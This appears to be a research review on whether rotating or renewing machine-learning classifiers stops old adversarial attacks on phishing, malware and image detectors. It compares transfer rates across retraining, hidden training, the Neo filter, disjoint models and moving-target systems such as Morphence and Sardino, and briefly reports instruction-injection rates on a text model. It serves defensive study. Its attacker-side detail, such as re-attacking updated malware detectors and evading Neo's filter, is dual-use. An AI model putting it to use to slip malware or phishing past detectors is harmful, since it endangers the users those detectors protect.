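A phisher is in a much better position than these users because a phisher can rewrite a page after each release, whereas a user's photo has to fool every future model unchanged. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also note that attacks on a deployed classifier favor the attacker, who can adapt once the defender has committed to a model. Their results are good evidence that old attacks become less effective over several generations of models, but they provide little evidence about how long a phisher would need to make new ones.

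### Why a weekly retrain changes less

An attack tends to transfer when the two models' gradients point in similar directions, because a change to the input that misleads one model then misleads the other. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, measured this in small networks that classify brain signals. They compared each original network with compressed versions and calculated

transfer efficiency = accuracy lost to transferred attacks / accuracy lost to direct attacks

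A transfer efficiency of 1 means that transferred attacks do as much damage as attacks crafted on the target itself. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers left the gradients almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. Attacks transferred between the original and 8-bit networks with efficiencies of 0.994 and 0.997, depending on which network they were crafted on. Removing half the weights and training the network further reduced the similarity to 0.921 and the efficiencies to 0.963 and 0.928. Rehman and Shafique don't regard this as proof that less similar gradients caused the drop in transfer, since the relationship was inconsistent when they compared individual subjects. Attacks crafted directly on each version worked about equally well.

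A weekly retrain normally keeps the architecture, the features and most of the training data, so the new model's gradients probably stay close to those of the previous version. A new generation can change the architecture, features, data and training method all at once. Older image experiments fit this explanation. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), attacks between two closely related networks succeeded more than 90% of the time, nearly twice as often as attacks from other designs.

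*TREND* (2020) compared ten networks that differed only in their random seed. On average, 8,166 adversarial images crafted on one network also fooled another, and this number varied by about 100. If the experiment used the standard test set of 10,000 images, at least 80% of the attacks still worked on the other network.

This is far above Magika's 35%. One likely reason is that the image attacks could alter every pixel slightly, while the Magika attack could change only ten bytes. An attack that relies on so few bytes may fail if the new model weights those bytes slightly differently. Phishers and malware authors aren't limited to ten bytes, so 35% is probably an underestimate of how many of their old attacks would still work.

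### Malware and phishing detectors

The best recent measurements for a security product come from Android malware detection. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used seven kinds of detector, three sets of features and 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. They added code from harmless apps to malware, without removing any of its functions, until it fooled one detector, and then tried the same files on another.

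When the two detectors had the same design but had trained on separate halves of the same year's apps, 59.4% of the files got past the second one. The figure was the same when the training data came from different years. A different architecture lowered it to 44.7%, and different features lowered it to 42.5%. Changing everything at once lowered it only to 41.3%.

A year's difference in the data thus had no measurable effect beyond that of using a different sample. These detectors shared no training data, but successive weekly releases would share most of theirs, so more than 59% of attacks would probably survive from one week to the next. Raising the survival rate in the earlier example from 0.35 to 0.59 increases average attack success under daily releases from 0.63 to 0.75.

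Attackers can also reuse their method instead of their files. McFadden and colleagues trained a program to choose which code to add to a malware file and when to check whether the detector still flagged it. The program needed only the detector's verdict, not its weights or scores. When they moved it to a detector with the same design but different training data, it got 96.6% of the malware through within 20 queries, using 3.6 on average. The result was the same when the training years differed. Even with a different architecture, feature set and year, it succeeded on 73.0%. An attacker who owns the device can run such a program unobserved within minutes of an update, so the re-attack time could be very short.

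McFadden and colleagues also tested regular updates over three years, the closest thing in this research to a real rotation schedule. Each month they retrained the detectors with 400 newly labelled apps but left the attack programs unchanged. The table gives averages over the three years. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. One attack program received the detectors' confidence scores, while the other received only their verdicts.

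| Training of the detector | F1 score on ordinary apps | Attack success with scores | Attack success with verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened once with attack samples | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened once, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened, with new attack samples every month | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

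Monthly updates worked very well against drift but barely helped against these attacks. Ordinary updates even weakened detectors that had been hardened. Vendors should therefore include fresh attack samples in every retraining run.

However, the near-zero rates depend on the attacker using methods familiar to the detectors. In another test, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors against half of the available code fragments. Attacks that used only those fragments succeeded 8.7% of the time, but attacks that could draw on the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time.

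The attack samples used for retraining also have to be realistic. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) compared retraining Android detectors on altered feature values, which might not correspond to any working app, with retraining them on modified real apps. Retraining on altered feature values gave little or no protection against modified real apps, and the gap between the two methods reached 96%. Retraining on one kind of modified app sometimes protected against other kinds as well.

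Retraining that catches every old attack may protect a classifier only briefly. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) describes a neural network that generates evasive malware samples. Detectors retrained on these samples caught all of them. The attacker then retrained the generator against the updated detectors, and detection fell to 0.29% for a random forest, 0.88% for a decision tree and zero for a third type of detector. An older generator did much worse in the same test, and the updated random forest still caught all of its new samples. How fast attackers recover therefore depends partly on the generator they use.

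*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) trained four types of phishing classifier on 11,055 websites described by 30 features. All four were very accurate on unaltered sites and about equally easy to evade, with a median cost of 2 for the lowest-cost successful set of changes. More than 80% of these lowest-cost evasions relied mainly on the same three features, all easy to change.

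The paper also proves that if some share of the detected phishing sites can escape detection through a single change of the easiest kind, no classifier using the same features can make evasion harder for that share. The experiment did not replay old attacks on retrained versions, so it does not show how many would still work. But a phisher who has already changed the most important features will probably get past a retrained classifier that still relies on them.

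### Fine-tuned and compressed versions

Vendors often adapt a public pretrained model to their own task. This may help attacks transfer, because versions adapted from the same model keep much of what that model learned. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared pretraining strongly increased transfer between detectors. It also notes that a low transfer rate may only mean that the two models are a poor match, so the failure of old attacks on a new version is no evidence that the new version is hard to attack directly.

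In *TRAP* (2026), an attack succeeded 48% of the time on a fine-tuned robot-control model and 18% of the time on a pretrained version without that fine-tuning. These models are not classifiers, but the result shows that fine-tuning can greatly change an attack's success rate even when the parent model is the same.

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) ran the same attacks on several versions of Laya, an open model that reads a text and picks one of several options. The study made 81 kinds of edit to 566 texts and counted successes only on texts that a version had classified correctly before the edit. Inserted instructions in new wording made the released version choose the attacker's option 59.3% of the time. The rate was 36.3% for a fine-tuned version whose training data included a few such instructions, and 3.1% for a version trained on many more.

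Invisible or look-alike characters made the three versions lose 36.2%, 34.9% and 35.3% of their correct answers, so fine-tuning on inserted instructions did not protect against them. Khan and P did not craft these edits against a particular version, so the figures are not strictly survival rates. But they do show that retraining can stop one kind of attack while leaving another about as effective as before.

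Compression seems to offer even less protection than fine-tuning. Besides the brain-signal results, *Breaking TinyML* (2026) reports that attacks crafted on substitute models transferred equally well to 8-bit hardware and full-precision models. It also says that its attack was less effective on full-precision models, which is hard to reconcile with equal transfer, but neither statement suggests that switching to 8-bit weights would stop old attacks.

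Updates can also make failed attacks work. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that a replacement model misclassified some adversarial images that the old model had classified correctly, even when the replacement was more robust overall. The survival rate leaves these out because it counts only attacks that worked before the update. An attacker who has kept failed attempts can try them again after an update.

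### Results by what changed

The rates in this table come from different tasks and measures, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What changed between versions | Task and conditions | Result on the other version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and order of data | File types, 10 bytes changed, one substitute | 35% success | Nasr and colleagues |
| Seed | Small images | 8,166 images transferred | *TREND* |
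| Seed and byte positions | File types, up to 4,096 substitutes | Above 90% success | Nasr and colleagues |
| Seed and secret key | File types, 50 bytes changed, 512 substitutes | 20% success | Nasr and colleagues |
| Sample of training data | Android malware | 59.4% success | McFadden and colleagues |
| Year of training data | Android malware | 59.4% success | McFadden and colleagues |
| Monthly data updates for three years | Android malware, unchanged attack programs | 88.5% to 98.2% success | McFadden and colleagues |
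| Architecture, closely related | Images | Above 90% success | *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* |
| Architecture | Android malware | 44.7% success | McFadden and colleagues |
| Features | Android malware | 42.5% success | McFadden and colleagues |
| Architecture, features and year | Android malware | 41.3% success | McFadden and colleagues |
| Model generation, 2015 to 2020 | Photographs | Loss of accuracy falls from 89% to 31% | Radiya-Dixit and colleagues |
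| Weights stored in 8 bits | Brain signals | Over 99% of the damage of direct attacks | Rehman and Shafique |
| Half the weights removed | Brain signals | 93% to 96% of the damage of direct attacks | Rehman and Shafique |
| Fine-tuning | Robot control | 18% success, down from 48% | *TRAP* |
| Fine-tuning with a few attack samples | Text, inserted instructions | 36.3% success, down from 59.3% | Khan and P |
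| Retraining on the old attacks | Malware | No success until the attacker retrained | *Mal-D2GAN* |

None of these studies measures how attacks lose effectiveness from day to day. The shortest interval is the month between updates in the Android experiment, and its results are averages over three years. The ImageNet comparison covers almost five years, but the models differ in much more than age. Since a year's gap in training data did not change the Android results, the number of days between releases may matter less than what the vendor changes in each one. A vendor that keeps its old releases could test this by crafting attacks against each of them and running those attacks on every later version.

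## Experiments on successive versions built to differ

Ordinary retraining leaves many old attacks working because nothing in it trains the new version to differ from the old ones. Ding and colleagues looked for a way to do this without collecting new data or changing the architecture. They considered models on servers, where an attacker breaks in and copies the model, the owner notices and deploys another version, and the attacker then copies that one too. Each version has to resist attacks crafted on every earlier version, and the owner cannot know in advance how many versions the service will need.

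The experiments measure success in two ways. Directional transfer, AT(M₁ → M₂), is the share of attacks crafted on version 1 that also fool version 2. Transfer in the opposite direction can differ, so the order of release matters. Compound transfer, AT({M₁, …, Mᵢ} → Mᵢ₊₁), is the share of attacks crafted on all earlier versions together that also fool the next version. This measure matters more for rotation.

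### Training on hidden data

Hidden training is a method that protects the class the attacker wants the model to choose, which would be "legitimate" for a phishing detector.

1. The owner trains an ordinary model on the task's own data. Its inner layers turn each input into a feature vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors of one class form a cluster.
2. The owner takes a vector at the edge of a cluster and multiplies it by a number between 1.1 and 1.5, which moves it farther from the real examples. The result is the hidden point h.
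3. An image generator produces 2,000 pictures unrelated to the task. The owner alters each picture, in up to 100 steps, until the ordinary model gives it a feature vector close to h.
4. The owner labels these pictures as members of the protected class, adds enough of them to equal 20% of that class's original training data, and trains a new model from scratch.
5. Repeating this for different hidden points gives a pool of 50 candidates. Before each release, the owner crafts attacks on all the versions released so far, runs them on the remaining candidates and deploys the candidate that they fool least often.

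The last step is a greedy search, which makes the best choice for the next release without planning further ahead. Each version uses a single hidden point per protected class because pictures scattered around several points would pull the model's decision boundary in different directions and partly cancel each other's effects.

Ding and colleagues prove that the choice of h matters in a simple case, a linear support vector machine that separates two classes of points in a plane with a straight line. They call the points that such a model wrongly assigns to the protected class its attackable region. A single hidden point can determine where the line runs. If the lines of two versions slope in opposite directions and cross in a suitable place, their attackable regions do not overlap and no attack transfers. If the hidden points are chosen randomly, there is a 50% chance that both lie on the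 same side, in which case many attacks transfer.

From the third version on, the regions in their construction overlap. In a worked example, the upper bound on compound transfer is 0.17 for four versions, 0.32 for six and 0.37 for eight. (These figures follow from the area formula in the appendix. The main text gives 0.37 for six and 0.40 for eight.) The same calculation gives 0.48 for 52 versions, a year of weekly releases, and the bound never exceeds 0.5.

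The bound applies to an attacker who picks at random among all the points that fooled any earlier version. The attackable regions of every second version are nested, so an attacker who chose points deep inside them could fool those versions much more often.

### Results on three image tasks

Ding and colleagues tested sequences of eight versions on small pictures of ten kinds of object (the CIFAR10 dataset), photographs of seven types of skin cancer and the faces of 1,283 people. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly for objects, from 92.1% to 91.4%, and for faces, from 98.9% to 98.6%. It rose from 88.7% to 90.5% for skin cancer, probably because the extra pictures helped a model with little training data.

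Directional transfer was low, averaging 19% for objects, 13% for skin cancer and 2% for faces. Compound transfer was higher. The table shows the results for objects, with one protected class. In the third column, the attacker used only examples that had fooled every earlier version. The last column adds a filter, described below, meant to detect attacks crafted on old versions.

| Earlier versions the attacker has | Attack success | Success of attacks that fooled all earlier versions | Attack success with the filter |
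|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 27% | 7% |
| 3 | 35% | 36% | 10% |
| 4 | 51% | 54% | 20% |
| 5 | 61% | 66% | 25% |
| 6 | 71% | 77% | 25% |
| 7 | 75% | 84% | 22% |

No single old version was consistently the best to attack from, so the rise comes largely from combining them. A vendor that tested each new release only against the one before it would miss this. Part of the rise may also come from the greedy search, which uses the best candidates first and leaves fewer good ones for later releases.

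Hidden training still gave more protection than changing the starting weights or the order of the training examples. It also did better than TRS, which trains a fixed group of models together to have dissimilar gradients. When the owner picked the unrelated pictures at random instead of searching for good ones, more than 90% of attacks transferred starting with the third version, and 99.9% did on the eighth. Protecting three classes at once raised compound transfer on the eighth version from 75% to 86%.

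These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the attacker used a standard technique on the leaked models and did not train new models with hidden data of the same kind. Ding and colleagues ask for tests with stronger attacks, but nobody seems to have published an independent attack on their versions. The case for versioning without new data depends largely on medical images being hard to obtain. Phishing pages and malware are much easier to collect, so attackers could train substitute models on them, as Nasr and colleagues did for Magika.

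Training the pool of 50 small models would fit into a weekly schedule. Based on the reported time per pass through the data, it takes about ten hours on one graphics card for the object task and about two days for the skin cancer task. Ding and colleagues did not test on ImageNet because training the pool would have taken too much computing.

### A filter for attacks on old versions

The filter comes from an earlier system, Neo. In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) also trained versions on unrelated pictures, but chose them at random and gave every class its own set. As they expected, this did not stop attacks from transferring. Without the filter, 86.6% of attacks crafted on a leaked version worked on its replacement, compared with 97.2% on the leaked version itself.

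Neo relies instead on a trace that the attack leaves. An attacker who optimizes an input on an old version drives that version's loss (a measure of how far the model is from giving a particular answer with full confidence) very low. On the new version the same input may still get the wrong label, but usually with a higher loss. An ordinary input has about the same loss on both. The filter therefore computes

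Δ(x) = the largest value, over all leaked versions Fⱼ, of ℓ(F_new(x), y) − ℓ(Fⱼ(x), y)

where ℓ is the loss and y the label that the new version gives to input x. If Δ exceeds a threshold, the system treats x as an attack. The owner sets the threshold on ordinary inputs, according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate and at least 98.9% at a 1% rate. It weakens with more leaks, because an input optimized on many versions at once fits each of them less tightly. With seven leaked versions of the object classifier, it caught 81% of attacks. Shan and colleagues counted how many leaks Neo could withstand before more than 20% of attacks on the next version succeeded. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the averages ranged from 7.1 to 10.9 across four image tasks and three kinds of attack. With no false alarms, Neo withstood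 about four leaks.

They also tried seven ways of getting around the filter. Some made the attack deliberately less optimal, and others altered the leaked models before crafting attacks on them. The most effective reduced the number of leaks the system could survive by 1.7. Inputs that fitted the old versions loosely enough to pass the filter often failed to fool the new one. In one test, fewer than 36% of the attacks transferred to the new version, and 37% of those also got past the filter.

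The later experiments were less favorable to Neo. When Ding and colleagues reran the random versions with the filter on the object task, after seven leaks, attacks on the eighth version succeeded 56% of the time. Shan and colleagues had reported a success rate of no more than about 20% at that point. The two tests differed in which classes they protected and how they selected attacks, which may explain some of the gap. The two groups share several members, so the retest was not run by opponents of Neo.

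By the 20% standard, hidden training survives only one leak without the filter. With the filter, it survives four, as the table shows.

On a device, a worse problem than accumulating leaks is that the filter detects only attacks crafted on earlier versions. An attacker who extracts the current version can craft an attack on that instead. The input then has a very low loss on the current version and probably a higher loss on the old versions, so Δ is small or negative and the filter lets it through.

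It would also be awkward to deploy on devices, because every input has to pass through every old version, so each release adds to the download and running time. After seven leaks, the time per image on a powerful graphics card rose from 5 to 35 milliseconds for the object task and from 13 to 91 milliseconds for ImageNet. If the time kept rising in proportion, a year of weekly releases would bring it to about 0.26 and 0.68 seconds, and a phone would take longer. A false-alarm rate of 5% is also far too high for a browser, which would flag one legitimate page in twenty.

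Many filters of other kinds read the classifier's internal values, and can fail if a new version arranges those values differently. *GraphRectify* (2026) adapts such a detector from one network to another, and improved the detector's performance in all three architecture changes tested. A vendor that combined rotation with such a detector would have to adapt or retrain the detector for each release.

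### Versions trained together

A vendor can also train several versions together, with a penalty when an attack on one also works on another. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) called such models adversarially disjoint in *What's in the box?!*. They proposed giving each user one model from the set at random, or holding some back and releasing them when attackers began to succeed against the current one.

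Their training minimizes a weighted sum of three kinds of loss. The first is the ordinary classification error of every model. The second is the similarity in direction between the models' gradients. The third is the transfer itself, which for each pair of models i and j is

max( Lᵢ(x + ε·∇Lⱼ) − Lᵢ(x), 0 )

Here x is a training image, Lᵢ is the error of model i on it, ∇Lⱼ is the direction that most increases the error of model j, and ε sets the size of the step. The term is positive whenever a change designed to mislead model j also misleads model i. A second version of the term covers attacks that change every pixel by the same amount.

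The similarity penalty did very little by itself. When Abdelnabi and Fritz trained three models with it alone, accuracy on attacks crafted on another model in the set was only 21%, compared with 85.9% with the transfer penalty alone and 96.2% with both. This may help explain why similarity unpairing, which works on gradient directions, gave Magika only limited protection.

Sets of three to eight models that classify the same ten kinds of object were at least 93.5% accurate on ordinary inputs, compared with 94.1% for a normal model. When attacks were made using another model, the set of eight was 92.1% accurate against one common method and 79.1% accurate against a method that pushes that other model into a very confident mistake. An adversarially trained comparison set was 8.3% accurate against the second method.

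Combining models did not help the attacker much either, as long as the target was not among them. In a set of four, attacks crafted on three models left the fourth with an accuracy of 96.9% in one case and 98.4% in another. Hidden training did far worse after three leaks, when 35% of attacks succeeded. The attacks and the counting rules differ, but joint training has an obvious advantage because every model can adjust to all the others. In a sequence of releases, the attacker already has the earlier models, which can no longer change.

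Abdelnabi and Fritz tested something close to a sequence of versions by adding a fifth model to four fixed ones. Its ordinary accuracy fell to 90.5%, and accuracy on transferred attacks was 88.7%, compared with 95.1% when they trained five models together with their best procedure. They regard adding models without retraining the whole set as an open problem.

The method did much worse in tests by Shan and colleagues, who released disjoint models one at a time. The models survived between 0.2 and 1.7 leaks on average, depending on the task and the attack, and varying the architecture and training settings made little difference. These results are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Shan and colleagues used the original code, but their object classifiers were only 86% accurate, so they may not have reproduced the models well. At the least, the method seems sensitive to how the models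 are trained and attacked.

Attacks crafted directly on the disjoint models reduced the accuracy of every model they included to about zero, even when they included all four. Abdelnabi and Fritz ask whether combining disjoint training with adversarial training could fix this. *Defense That Attacks* gives some reason for doubt, since it found higher transfer across 36 adversarially trained architectures.

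Avoiding shared parts may matter more than training networks to differ. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested networks that compare satellite images and had not been trained to differ. Attacks succeeded 88% of the time on the network they were crafted on and an average of 4.4% of the time on the others. The highest success rate on another network, 26.6%, was between two networks with the same type of encoder, the part that first turns an image into features.

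To imitate a car's software updates, *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested two driving models with the same type of visual network but different later layers. Attack patches crafted on one model worked about as well on the other as if the attacker had known the other model's weights. Fine-tuning the target model did not stop them. These results suggest replacing a pretrained encoder between releases if the aim is to stop old attacks.

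### A different copy for every device

Joint training produces too few models to give each device its own, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models. If each new installation received one of eight disjoint models at random, an attacker would need about 22 installations on average to collect all eight. A single attack crafted against all eight might then work on every device.

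Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, make differing copies of one trained model without retraining it. They add a component that creates steep bumps and holes in the model's scores, at different positions in each copy. An attacker's search for a misclassified input tends to end at one of these places, and the input found there usually fails on other copies. For traffic signs, 0.5% of attacks found on one copy worked on another, compared with 6.5% for independently trained models. Even 6.5% is low, perhaps because the attack in this test uses only a model's answers and shrinks its changes to the input until they barely succeed.

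In a follow-up, *Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023), attack success rose linearly with the number of copies the attackers combined. Attacks that used more copies also exploited the original model shared by all copies more. Adjusting the added component's strength for each input limited success to about 15%, however many copies the attackers had.

This is closer to memory randomization than rotation is, but both studies assume that attackers can query their copies but cannot read the weights. Zhang, Xu and their colleagues suggest using protected hardware to prevent attackers from reading them. Attackers who could read the weights could probably separate the added component from the shared model and craft attacks directly on the shared model, and those attacks might work on many devices.

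### When the attacker can download each version

Hidden training and Neo both depend on the owner noticing each leak. This is plausible for servers, because the owner can discover a theft through intrusion detection and access logs. But the vendor of a shipped classifier would have to treat every version as leaked on the day of release.

The benefit then lasts only for the re-attack time. In the earlier timing example, with weekly releases and a half-day re-attack time, average attack success is 0.84 at a survival rate of 7% and 0.89 at 75%. These rates are the best and worst results for hidden training in the table, so the choice between them hardly matters to a vendor with weekly releases. With daily releases the averages are 0.49 and 0.83, so the difference matters a good deal, but the vendor would reach the eighth version in just over a week.

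Even a 7% survival rate may give less protection than it seems to. The experiments measure how many old attacks work if the attacker sends them all without checking. An attacker who owns a device can first test the old attacks on the new version and send only those that pass. Out of 1,000 old attacks, about 70 would be ready within minutes of the update. A phisher who needs one particular page to pass could prepare variants of it. If each variant independently had a 7% chance of surviving, 32 variants would give a 90% chance that at least one did. Real variants would tend to fail together, so the phisher might need more, but producing them is easy to automate.

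Low transfer could still help during the adoption lag, when devices run different versions and an attack on one version might fail on the others. But it helps only against attackers who target a single version. More than 90% of the joint attacks that Ding and colleagues crafted fooled every earlier version in the sequence.

Weekly rotation needs 52 versions a year. Ding and colleagues tested sequences of eight, Abdelnabi and Fritz trained at most eight models together, and Neo's best average was about 11 leaks. At one a week, eight releases would last less than two months, and 11 leaks would take less than three. A pool of 50 candidates would run out before the end of the year, and the greedy search would have almost no candidates left to choose from for the last releases. The vendor could train more candidates, and fresh training data or a new architecture might make old attacks less useful,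 but nobody has tested a sequence close to that long.

All these experiments also used images. A phishing classifier with 30 features leaves much less room for unrelated training examples to change what the model learns. File classifiers such as Magika have far more inputs, so they might suit the method better.

If a vendor can produce only about ten versions that differ enough, a fixed weekly schedule uses them up whether or not anyone is attacking. The vendor may do better to keep a few in reserve and release one during a large attack, as Abdelnabi and Fritz proposed. The attackers would then have to start again when a delay hurts them most.

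## Experiments on systems that renew their models automatically

A vendor that cannot train enough different versions itself could have the software generate them, but few research systems do this. In *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection*, Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews (2026) reviewed work on changing models to resist attack, with internet-connected devices in mind. Among 122 relevant papers, they found four systems that generate new models during operation and discard the old ones: Morphence, DeepMTD, Sardino and MTDroid. Several others switch among a fixed set of models, which a capable attacker can eventually learn in full.

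### A pool of models that expires

Morphence (Amich and Eshete, 2021) answers queries with a pool of similar models and replaces the whole pool after a set number of queries.

1. The defender trains an accurate base model, makes n copies of it and adds small random numbers to each copy's weights.
2. The defender retrains each copy on its own altered version of the training data, for example with the images rotated or shifted. Retraining restores the accuracy that the random changes cost, and the different data keeps the copies from becoming alike again. If a copy remains too inaccurate, the defender starts it again with smaller changes.
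3. Some of the copies, p out of n, also get adversarial training. The others don't, because it would lower their accuracy on ordinary inputs.
4. Each input goes to all n copies, and the system returns the answer of the most confident one.
5. After Q queries the system retires the pool and switches to another that it has prepared in the background.

The query budget Q cannot be arbitrarily small, because the system must not run out of pools. Amich and Eshete require

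Q > T_pool / (K · T_query)

where T_pool is the time needed to generate a pool, T_query the time needed to answer a query and K the number of pools in reserve. If generating a pool took 45 minutes, a query took 10 milliseconds and one pool was in reserve, each pool would have to serve at least 270,000 queries. The experiments used a budget of only 1,000, but Amich and Eshete had generated all five pools beforehand. They did not test whether generation could keep up.

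The renewal test used repeated queries to attack the first pool of models, then replayed the successful attacks on the next four pools. About 87% of these attacks failed on the later pools for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but only about 21% failed for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of objects.

The difference comes mostly from how easily attacks transfer between copies of the same base model. In pools of four copies without adversarial training, 40% of the attacks that fooled one MNIST copy also fooled another, compared with 78% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is almost the same as the survival rate across pools, so a copy in a new pool apparently differed from the old copies no more than the old copies differed from each other. This makes sense because every pool starts from the same base model. Altering the training data reduced the CIFAR-10 transfer rate only slightly,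 from 84% to 78%.

Amich and Eshete also point out that the CIFAR-10 base model was only 84% accurate, against more than 99% for MNIST, and that adversarial training worked better on MNIST. This may be why the survival rate for MNIST was well below 40%. But the 87% figure is probably based on few attacks. The same kind of attack lowered Morphence's accuracy on MNIST by little more than one percentage point, so there were few successful ones to replay. The CIFAR-10 results are the better guide to harder tasks.

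The attackers in these experiments either had the base model's weights or could only send queries, and none could read the weights of the models in a pool. One strong attack reduced the base model's accuracy on MNIST to zero but left Morphence at 97.75%. This shows only that the attack transferred badly from the base model to its copies. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) added a detector that sends unusual inputs to the adversarially trained copies, but the system still retires its pools after a number of queries.

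A query budget makes some sense as a renewal trigger on a server, where an attacker's own queries use it up. It would work poorly on phones, because an attacker would use up only the budget on their own phone. A victim's phone handles far fewer queries and would keep its old pool for a long time.

### Devices that train their own models

*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) describes a system in which each device makes its own models after leaving the factory. The main example is a car that recognizes road signs. The car adds random numbers to the weights of the factory model, retrains the result on stored training data and repeats this until it has, say, 20 new models. It can do so after each factory update or whenever its computer is idle, such as while an electric car charges overnight. A later version of the system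 is called DeepMTD.

Retraining from the factory model with small random changes took 11 or 12 passes through the data, compared with 22 to 44 for training from scratch. Making 20 road-sign models took about 45 minutes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer with a graphics processor. If the board drew the full 30 watts of its highest power setting, this would use about 22 watt-hours, more than a typical phone battery holds.

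Song and colleagues first tested attacks built against the factory model on a separately trained model of the same design. The attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time for digits, 17.3% for CIFAR-10 and 7.2% for road signs. These rates are far below Morphence's 79%, but the attack was set to make the smallest change that would fool the factory model. Such an input barely crosses the boundary between two classes, so a slightly different model often classifies it correctly. When Song and colleagues allowed larger changes, more attacks also fooled the second model.

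The car runs its new models on each image and takes a majority vote, treating disagreement as a sign of attack. With 20 models and large enough random changes, the vote was right for about 98% of the adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 and road signs. It did worse on digits. Models trained from scratch resisted nearly all the attacks on digits, so the retrained copies evidently kept some of the factory model's weaknesses.

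Disagreement is also common on ordinary images. At the strictest setting, more than 20% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures set off the alarm. For road signs, Song and colleagues suggest a setting at which the car would ask the driver about 4% of ordinary signs. Running 20 models on every image takes time, but the car can stop running them as soon as enough agree. Depending on the setting, this took three to eight models on average, and between a fifth and half of the time needed to run all 20.

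The attacker in this study had the factory model and the training data but not the retrained models. Song and colleagues exclude attackers who extract the retrained models from the car, because someone with physical access to a car has more direct ways to cause harm. The same reasoning applies to a victim's phone. Attackers could still extract models from their own phones, but those models would differ from the victim's.

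### New models for every video frame

Retraining can drain a car's battery and requires the training data to stay on the device. *Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues) avoids both problems with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes random numbers as input, so new numbers give a new classifier. Its training loss has one term that rewards accurate classifiers and another that rewards variety among their weights. A second network learns at the same time to make adversarial examples against the classifiers, so that the hypernetwork learns to produce classifiers that resist such examples.

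On the same board as before, the hypernetwork produced 100 road-sign classifiers in about 10 milliseconds, or 0.1 milliseconds each, which is fast enough to use a new set of classifiers for every video frame. Retraining had taken more than two minutes per model, about 1.35 million times as long. In road tests, the system varied the size of the set to fit the available computing time and kept up with 30 frames a second.

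The classifiers were small, with two convolutional layers, and Song and colleagues suggest compressing larger models before using the method on them. The 100,000 generated classifiers had accuracies from 94.6% to 96.9%, compared with 96.6% for a conventionally trained one. Checking a set of 100 on 4,410 test images before use takes 7.2 seconds, so a device that checks every set can renew its models every few seconds but not for every frame.

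In the main tests, the attacker had the training data and crafted attacks on a substitute model. Two attacks tailored to each image fooled the substitute on 97.4% and 100% of images but got past Sardino only 3.7% and 2.5% of the time. Two others, which used one pattern for all images, fooled the substitute on 45% and 33% of images and got past Sardino 8.5% and 11.8% of the time. About 2% of ordinary images caused false alarms. The results assume that a person looks at every flagged image and classifies it correctly, which would be unrealistic for most phone software.

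Song and colleagues also tested an attacker who had the exact set of classifiers in use. These attacks succeeded 52% of the time when the false-alarm rate was 1.1%, and 37% of the time when it was 5.2%. This seems to be the only test of these renewal systems in which the attacker could read the current weights.

If the device generated a new set of classifiers for every frame, reading the current weights would help an attacker little, because the device would discard them before the attacker could use them to craft an attack. But the hypernetwork stays the same, and an attacker who owns the device can extract it and generate as many sets of classifiers as needed. Song and colleagues found that the defense did much better against attacks crafted on sets generated this way than against an attacker with the current set. They did not report how success changes as the attacker generates more sets.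 An attack that fools most of the classifiers a hypernetwork can produce would keep working until the vendor replaced the hypernetwork, so protection against it would again depend on how often the vendor issues updates.

### Tests on malware detectors

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested Morphence, DeepMTD and two systems with fixed sets of models on Android and Windows malware. One of the fixed systems, Rashid and Such's own *StratDef* (2022), trains candidate models of several types in advance, selects a varied group suited to the expected level of threat, and draws one for each prediction. The other, MTDeep, likewise picks among a few neural networks.

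One attack was designed specifically for targets that might change. The attacker submits at most about 1,500 programs to the detector and uses its verdicts to train four substitute models: a decision tree, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine. The attacker keeps only the adversarial examples that fool at least three of the four. In another attack, the attacker adds features from harmless programs to a malware sample until the detector classifies it as harmless. The table shows the highest success rate against any of the defenses tested, which also included voting schemes and a single adversarially trained network.

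| Attack | Android (DREBIN data) | Windows (SLEIPNIR data) | Android, 2017–2018 (AndroZoo data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples crafted on substitutes | 96.3% | 42.3% | 96.1% |
| Repeated queries | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Repeated queries, with access to the training data | 99% | 94% | 100% |

The rates for Windows are lower partly because the attacker could only add features there, but could also remove them on Android. All the attacks altered lists of features under rules meant to keep the malware working, but Rashid and Such did not build and run the altered programs. The Android experiments of Berger and colleagues suggest that results for altered features may not hold for real apps.

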